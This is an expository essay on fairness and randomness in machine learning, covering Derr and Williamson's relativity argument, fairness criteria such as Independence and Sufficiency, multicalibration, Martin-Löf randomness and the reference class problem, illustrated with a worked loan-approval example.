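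Under actuarial fairness in insurance, everyone pays a premium equal to their own risk. As *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out, a group with a lower average risk then pays less on average, which violates Independence.

Equal approval rates may not be enough to protect a group. *When fairness metrics fail* (2024) shows that Independence alone does not rule out a disadvantage, but that requiring the prediction and the true label together to be independent of the group does. This stronger condition requires the true labels themselves to be independent of the group, so the lender in the loan example could not satisfy it with any set of decisions.

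### Fair predictors without coin tosses

Another of the four consequences is that fair predictors are "randomizers". Enforcing Independence makes a lender's predictions random relative to the group, and enforcing Separation does the same among people who share a true label. Sufficiency differs because its sequence consists of true labels, which the lender does not control.

The lender can be a randomizer without tossing a coin. It could score all the applicants and approve the 41 with the highest scores in each group of 100. Anyone who knew the scores and the groups could work out every decision, but the approval rate would be 41% in both groups, so the decisions would be random only relative to group membership.

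Williamson had already worked on rules of this kind. In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) studied how to balance accuracy against two common measures of fairness. They proved that the best classifier compares each person's estimated probability of a positive label with a threshold that can differ from person to person. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) finds that the best rule with several sensitive features also adjusts thresholds in this way.

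Some methods do use chance. The algorithms in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) produce a probability distribution over classifiers, so that the classifier applied to an applicant can be chosen at random. But Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) write in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that the field's tools are "almost exclusively deterministic", which they consider a fault.

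Jain and colleagues rely on the philosopher John Broome, whom Derr and Williamson also cite when they note how often fairness and randomness appear together. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney. Simply giving it to one overrides the other's claim, whereas a lottery gives both a chance. If one claim is stronger, Broome would give that patient a better chance while still giving the other some chance.

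This connection between fairness and randomness differs from the one in Proposition 1. In one lottery that Jain and colleagues describe, a person's chance in each draw is the strength of their claim divided by the total strength of all remaining claims. If two equally large groups have average claims of 0.5 and 0.2, the first winner comes from the first group with probability 5/7, so a lottery can violate Independence. It is also possible to satisfy Independence with a rule that doesn't use chance.

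### When fairness costs accuracy

Derr and Williamson also use the proposition to explain why fairness usually makes predictions less accurate. An accurate predictor uses every connection between the outcome and people's attributes, including their group, whereas a fair predictor discards some of this information.

The loan example fits this explanation. The lender is right about 160 of the 200 applicants, or 80%. To raise the second group's approval rate to 50%, it has to approve 18 of the 68 people it had refused. If it picks them at random, about 17 of them would not repay, and accuracy falls to 72%. The lender still uses group membership, since it needs to know who belongs to the second group, but it has removed the connection between group and approval. This lowers accuracy because the groups repay at different rates. Menon and Williamson show more generally that the loss of accuracy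 depends on how closely the probability of the outcome is aligned with the probability of belonging to the group.

The explanation does not apply to Sufficiency. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019), in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, show that in many settings, training a program only for accuracy brings it close to Sufficiency. They also prove that violations of Independence and Separation get worse as the program's scores approach the best possible ones.

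Whether fairness lowers accuracy also depends on which labels are used to measure accuracy. Derr and Williamson cite *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) for the claim that it usually does, but Wick, Panda and Tristan argue that the conflict can disappear. If past hiring decisions were biased, a program that imitates them will look accurate when tested against other decisions with the same bias. Wick, Panda and Tristan therefore simulated data for which they knew both the true labels and a biased version, including data modeled on COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants in Florida. The fairer programs were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the true ones.

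They designed the simulation so that the true labels do not depend on the group, which makes this result much less surprising. They note that the result was still not guaranteed, because a program that guesses at random is also fair. They also say that enforcing fairness could reduce accuracy where the groups really differ. So the loss of accuracy is real for a lender whose records are correct and whose groups repay at different rates. If the records understate how reliably one group repays, some of the apparent loss comes from the records.

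### Fairness to every group, and to overlapping groups

Derr and Williamson conclude that perfectly fair data either does not exist or is "statistically useless", although they observe that people sometimes talk as if it existed and were merely unavailable. They interpret such data as a sequence that is independent of every possible group. By Kamke's objection, only a sequence that eventually repeats one value forever meets this standard. The same problem arises with 200 loan applicants. The approved applicants are themselves a group, with an approval rate of 100%, so the lender could be fair to every group only by approving everyone or no one.

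This follows from a very demanding interpretation of fairness. Someone who wants fair data might only want records undistorted by past discrimination, or data independent of a few named groups, and both can exist. But the argument does rule out fairness to all groups at once. Kearns and colleagues reach the same conclusion without relying on von Mises. They note that one could call any imperfect classifier unfair to the people it misclassified, a group that nobody could have named in advance.

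Someone therefore has to choose the groups, and a short list can leave a lot out. Suppose two groups each contain half the population and overlap, so that they divide people into four equal cells. A lender approves everyone who is in both groups or in neither, and refuses everyone else:

| | In the second group | Not in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| In the first group | 100% approved | 0% approved |
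| Not in the first group | 0% approved | 100% approved |

The approval rate is 50% in each group and in the whole population, so approvals are fair to both groups under Definition 4. But the rate among people who belong to both groups is 100%. In Kearns and colleagues' version, a classifier accepts only black men and white women. It accepts black and white people at the same rate, and likewise men and women, but rejects every black woman.

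Derr and Williamson note in a one-sentence footnote that intersections of sensitive groups are not necessarily independent. Under their definition, anyone who wants to protect an overlap has to list it as its own group. In an infinite population, the overlap might not even settle to a fixed share. For example, suppose the population is a sequence and the first group holds the odd positions. Suppose also that the sequence is divided into blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the second group holds the odd positions in every other block and the even positions in the rest. Each group makes up half the population, but the share in both keeps swinging between about one sixth and one third as more of the sequence is counted.

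Kearns and colleagues found similar unfairness to overlapping groups when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common fairness algorithms often satisfied their constraints for single groups but substantially violated them for combinations of groups. Listing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so with 200 applicants, at least 824 combinations would be empty.

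## Whether a broad class of groups can settle the choice

A lender choosing which groups to protect could try to protect every group that anyone can define precisely. Mathematicians tried something similar with randomness. Kamke had shown that almost no sequence is random relative to all selection rules, so they looked for a very large set of rules that would not seem arbitrary. Many settled on the rules that a computer program can carry out.

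### Every rule a program can carry out

In 1940 the American logician Alonzo Church proposed calling a sequence random if every selection rule that a program can carry out is admissible. Programs are finite texts, so one can number them, and such sequences therefore exist by Wald's theorem.

In 1966, Per Martin-Löf proposed a stricter definition, in which a random sequence passes every statistical test that a program can carry out, including tests of things other than frequency. Ville's sequence, in which the 1s never outnumber the 0s, can be random in Church's sense but not in Martin-Löf's. Derr and Williamson acknowledge that other mathematicians reached the same definition by asking which sequences nobody can compress or no gambler can beat. This agreement is the best reason to think that Martin-Löf found the right definition of randomness rather than one of many.

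For fairness, the attraction is that nobody would have to draw up a list, so a lender could not leave out an inconvenient minority.

Derr and Williamson objected that the groups a program can pick out have no clear ethical meaning and might not include women. Suppose, for example, that men and women apply in an order that resembles a series of fair coin tosses. With probability one, the list that marks each woman with a 1 and each man with a 0 is random in Martin-Löf's sense. If the lender approves every woman and refuses every man, its approvals are identical to that list. Martin-Löf's tests use only the sequence of approvals, not the applicants' files, so the approvals pass every test even though the lender decides by sex alone.

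One could repair the definition by letting the programs read each applicant's file. A program could then pick out the women if the file records sex. But the protected groups would depend on what the lender chose to record.

A finite population has the opposite problem, because every group is computable by a program that lists its members. With 200 applicants there are 2²⁰⁰ possible groups, and one of them consists of exactly the people the lender approved. A useful restriction therefore has to limit how complex the programs may be. For example, there are fewer than 2⁵⁰ programs shorter than 50 bits, so allowing only these would exclude nearly all the groups. Which groups remain would depend on the programming language, since a definition that takes one short command in one language may take a page in another.

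### Calibration in many groups at once

Computer scientists have developed this approach mainly for calibration. A predictor f, which gives each applicant a probability of repaying, is calibrated if for every predicted value v

P(Y = 1 | f = v) = v.

Of the applicants with a prediction of 0.3, for instance, 30% repay. In 2018 Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which requires the same within every group c of a large class C:

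P(Y = 1 | f = v, the applicant belongs to c) = v.

In practice people allow small deviations, up to a tolerance ε.

Suppose that half of each group in the loan example own their homes and half rent:

| | Repay | Predicted from group alone | Predicted from group and housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, homeowners | 35 of 50 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| First group, renters | 15 of 50 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Second group, homeowners | 15 of 50 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
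| Second group, renters | 5 of 50 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The predictions based on group alone are calibrated in both groups, since 50% of the first group and 20% of the second repay. They are not calibrated among homeowners, because 70% of the homeowners with a prediction of 0.5 repay. The predictions in the last column are calibrated in both groups and also among homeowners and among renters.

The lender can get from one column to the other by repeatedly finding a group where the predictions are wrong and correcting them. Raising the prediction from 0.5 to 0.7 for the first group's homeowners, who are a quarter of all applicants, lowers the average squared error by 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01. The error cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must end. Adding groups in this way makes the lender's predictions more accurate, whereas enforcing Independence usually makes them less accurate.

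Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, connect multicalibration to pseudorandomness. Something is pseudorandom if a stated set of tests cannot distinguish it from something truly random, even if a stronger test could. They define multicalibration similarly, by comparing each applicant's real outcome with a simulated one, which is "repays" with the predicted probability. An observer sees the prediction, either the real or the simulated outcome, and whether the applicant belongs to a given group. The predictor is multicalibrated if, for every group in the class, the probability of anything the observer might see differs by at most ε between the real and simulated versions.

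This definition lets them apply theorems from one field to the other. Cryptographers have studied when someone can fake a few leaked bits of information about a secret well enough to pass a set of tests. Dwork and colleagues show that this is essentially the same problem as multiaccuracy, a weaker requirement that the average prediction match the average outcome in each group. From a known limit on such fakes, they conclude that it is not possible in general to find a multiaccurate predictor simpler than the functions that define the groups. A lender that wants to protect groups with complicated definitions may therefore need a complicated predictor.

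They also find that a strict form of multicalibration closely matches Szemerédi's regularity lemma, a theorem about dividing large, dense networks into parts whose connections look random. They use a multicalibration algorithm to prove a new version of the hardcore lemma, which is roughly the result that a hard-to-compute function looks random on some part of its inputs.

These results go much deeper than Proposition 1. The broad class also needs surprisingly little data. Dwork and colleagues' bounds depend on the number of groups only through its logarithm, so going from a thousand groups to a million just doubles that term. But in every theorem, someone has specified the class in advance. Pseudorandomness is also relative to a set of tests, so the connection supports Derr and Williamson's view that fairness and randomness are both relative.

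### One person in many groups

A first-group renter might ask whether her true chance of repaying is 0.5 or 0.3. This is the reference class problem, which goes back to the philosophers John Venn and Hans Reichenbach. A person belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and it is unclear which frequency to use as that person's probability.

The philosopher Lily Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, uses the problem against a common defense of calibration, that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to. In Hu's example, an algorithm gives a score of 8, meaning an 80% chance of some outcome, to people in eight equally large categories of race, age and sex. One of them is Emily, a white woman aged 20. Her chance depends on where one counts her:

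| Group | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| People aged 20 | 80% |
| White people aged 20 | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women | 65% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

The algorithm is calibrated by race, by age and by both combined, but not by sex. Narrowing the group can lower or raise the figure, which falls from women to white women and rises again when age is added. Hu argues that calibration can tell us what Emily's score means only if we already know the right group for her. But if we had a general method for finding that group, we could look up its frequency and would not need calibration to interpret the score.

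Multicalibration would correct this algorithm if the class included combinations of race, age and sex. Hu replies that this helps only to the extent that it comes closer to solving the reference class problem. As long as a predictor makes any errors, it is miscalibrated for some group, such as the people it is wrong about. Learning that Emily has a disability, for example, could change her probability again.

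Hu draws on a 2007 paper by Alan Hájek, who argues that the problem arises in every major interpretation of probability. Someone who treats probabilities as betting rates still has to decide which facts about Emily to consider, and could arrive at 67.5% or 70%. So Derr and Williamson would still have to choose groups if they gave up von Mises's theory, and their critics cannot blame that choice on his use of frequencies.

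Predicting for many people at once makes the problem smaller. Hu cites a 2023 procedure by Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein for reconciling two predictors that disagree. Suppose one lender predicts from group alone and another from housing alone. Since 50 of the 100 homeowners and 20 of the 100 renters repay, the second lender predicts 0.5 for homeowners and 0.2 for renters. Both lenders are calibrated in the groups they use, but they disagree about the first group's renters (0.5 against 0.2) and the second group's homeowners (0.2 against 0.5). In fact 30% repay in each case, so the disagreement reveals errors in both predictors.

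This works in general. If one predictor is more than ε above the other for everyone in some set of people, their average predictions for that set differ by more than ε, so at least one average is wrong by more than ε/2. Correcting it lowers the squared error, and the process has to end. For two predictors with an average squared error of at most 0.1, about 34,000 records are enough to bring them within five percentage points of each other for 95% of people. This number does not grow with the amount of information in each person's file.

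Two predictors can agree and still both be wrong. After these corrections, both lenders would still predict 0.5 for the first group's homeowners, 70% of whom repay, until someone checked the original groups again. Hu also objects that more accurate predictions do not establish what any one score means. That is true for Emily, who might be among the remaining 5%. But a lender that makes thousands of decisions is better off because it no longer has to choose arbitrarily between two equally well-supported predictors that treat many applicants differently.

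### What changes when the criterion is calibration

The best argument for a broad class is that calibration, unlike Independence, does not become trivial when it applies to every group. To make its approvals independent of all groups, a lender has to approve everyone or no one. But suppose it could predict 1 for the 70 applicants who would repay and 0 for the other 130. Its predictions would differ between applicants and still be calibrated in every group, because everyone with a prediction of 1 would repay and nobody with a prediction of 0 would.

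This fits Derr and Williamson's own definitions, though it looks like a counterexample. A predictor that is calibrated both inside and outside a group satisfies Sufficiency for that group. By Kamke's objection, the true labels of people with the same prediction can be independent of every group only if those labels are all the same, at least from some point on. In a finite population, the lender has then separated those who will repay from those who will not. By the same argument, complete Independence is useless to a lender, but complete Sufficiency is the best possible result. Derr and Williamson's remark that "perfectly fair" data would be statistically useless therefore does not apply to Sufficiency.

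No real lender predicts perfectly, but a lender can be calibrated in every group that its records can define if it predicts the actual repayment rate for each combination of recorded features. The last column of the housing table shows these predictions for a lender that records group and housing, and the column before it shows them for a lender that records only group. A first-group renter gets 0.3 from one lender and 0.5 from the other even though both are calibrated in every group they can define, so the choice of groups now depends on which features a lender records.

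Requiring Independence for a class this broad would be absurd. The class would include the rich and the poor, so approvals could not depend on income, or on anything else in the records. The lender would have to approve everyone, refuse everyone or draw lots.

So a broad class of groups answers the relativity argument only in part, and only by changing which kind of fairness is meant. A lender that predicted perfectly and approved everyone who would repay would approve 50% of the first group and 20% of the second. Calibration, however many groups it covers, doesn't help someone who thinks this gap is unjust, perhaps because past discrimination made the second group poorer.

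The tolerance, ε, matters too. Under the definition that Dwork and colleagues use, with ε = 0.02, a lender could predict that nobody in a group making up 1% of applicants will repay, when all of them will, and still count as multicalibrated if its other predictions were right. For any ε, however small, they also construct a predictor that satisfies the definition but, at most predicted values, badly misjudges some group, a different one for each value.

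Someone also has to choose the label, because predictions that match records which understate how reliably women repay will understate it as well.

### Derr and Williamson's move towards calibration

Derr and Williamson had noticed the connection to calibration themselves. At the end of *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning*, they conjecture that unpredictability can also link fairness to randomness, and cite Dwork and colleagues for a formal result of this kind. They add that this work still lacks a thorough discussion of fairness to individuals as opposed to groups, and that how people are sorted into groups deserves its own study.

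In *Four Facets of Forecast Felicity*, Derr and Williamson (2024) develop the idea as a game. A forecaster announces a probability P that an event will happen. A gambler then chooses a bet that, according to P, should not make money on average. Finally, the outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The gambler's best bets pay α(y − P), where α is a stake the gambler sets before seeing the outcome.

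Suppose the lender forecasts 0.35 for all 200 applicants, and the gambler stakes one euro on each member of the first group. Fifty of them repay, so the gambler wins 50 − 100 × 0.35 = 15 euros. If the lender forecasts 0.5 for the first group, the same bets break even, but betting only on the group's homeowners wins 35 − 50 × 0.5 = 10 euros. Betting on a group therefore tests whether its average forecast matches its average outcome. The gambler can test calibration at a particular predicted value by betting only when the forecaster announces that value.

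If the gambler cannot get rich, the forecasts are good or, as Derr and Williamson point out, the outcomes are equally random relative to the forecasts. Their earlier equivalence is roughly the special case in which everyone gets the same forecast p, since the gambler then fails to profit from a group only if the group's frequency is also p. With individual forecasts, groups can have different frequencies if their forecasts differ to match. The game also removes a weakness of the earlier definition by letting the gambler use past results. A gambler who used them to bet on the doubled coin tosses would quickly make money against a forecast of 1/2.

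But the gambler's strategies must still be limited. If every strategy were allowed, each imperfect forecaster would lose to some strategy, and no interesting sequence of outcomes would be random. The usual limit is to allow only strategies that a program can carry out, which under some conditions leads back to Martin-Löf's definition. Choosing which strategies to allow is much like choosing which groups to protect.

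Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2026), in *Three Types of Calibration using Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, find that people want calibration for two reasons. They may want predictions to come true on average, so that the outcome occurs for 80% of the people given a prediction of 0.8. Or they may want to estimate in advance the losses from their decisions. Their 2025 preprint gives the example of a system that Wisconsin schools used to predict whether students would graduate on time. The predicted probabilities did not match the graduation rates, but students in the "high risk" category did graduate less often than the others. Whether the system was calibrated depends on whether one cares about the probabilities or the categories.

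They also write in the preprint that the choice of groups is independent of the choice of calibration notion. A lender that has chosen a definition of calibration still has to decide which groups to require it for.

Derr's dissertation, also called *Four Facets of Forecast Felicity* (2026), returns to relativity. Derr argues that randomness and measurability (which events have a probability at all) are modeling choices that depend on the context, rather than universally given parts of a model, and that they help determine whether a forecast succeeds. The dissertation ends with a questionnaire for people who make or use forecasts.
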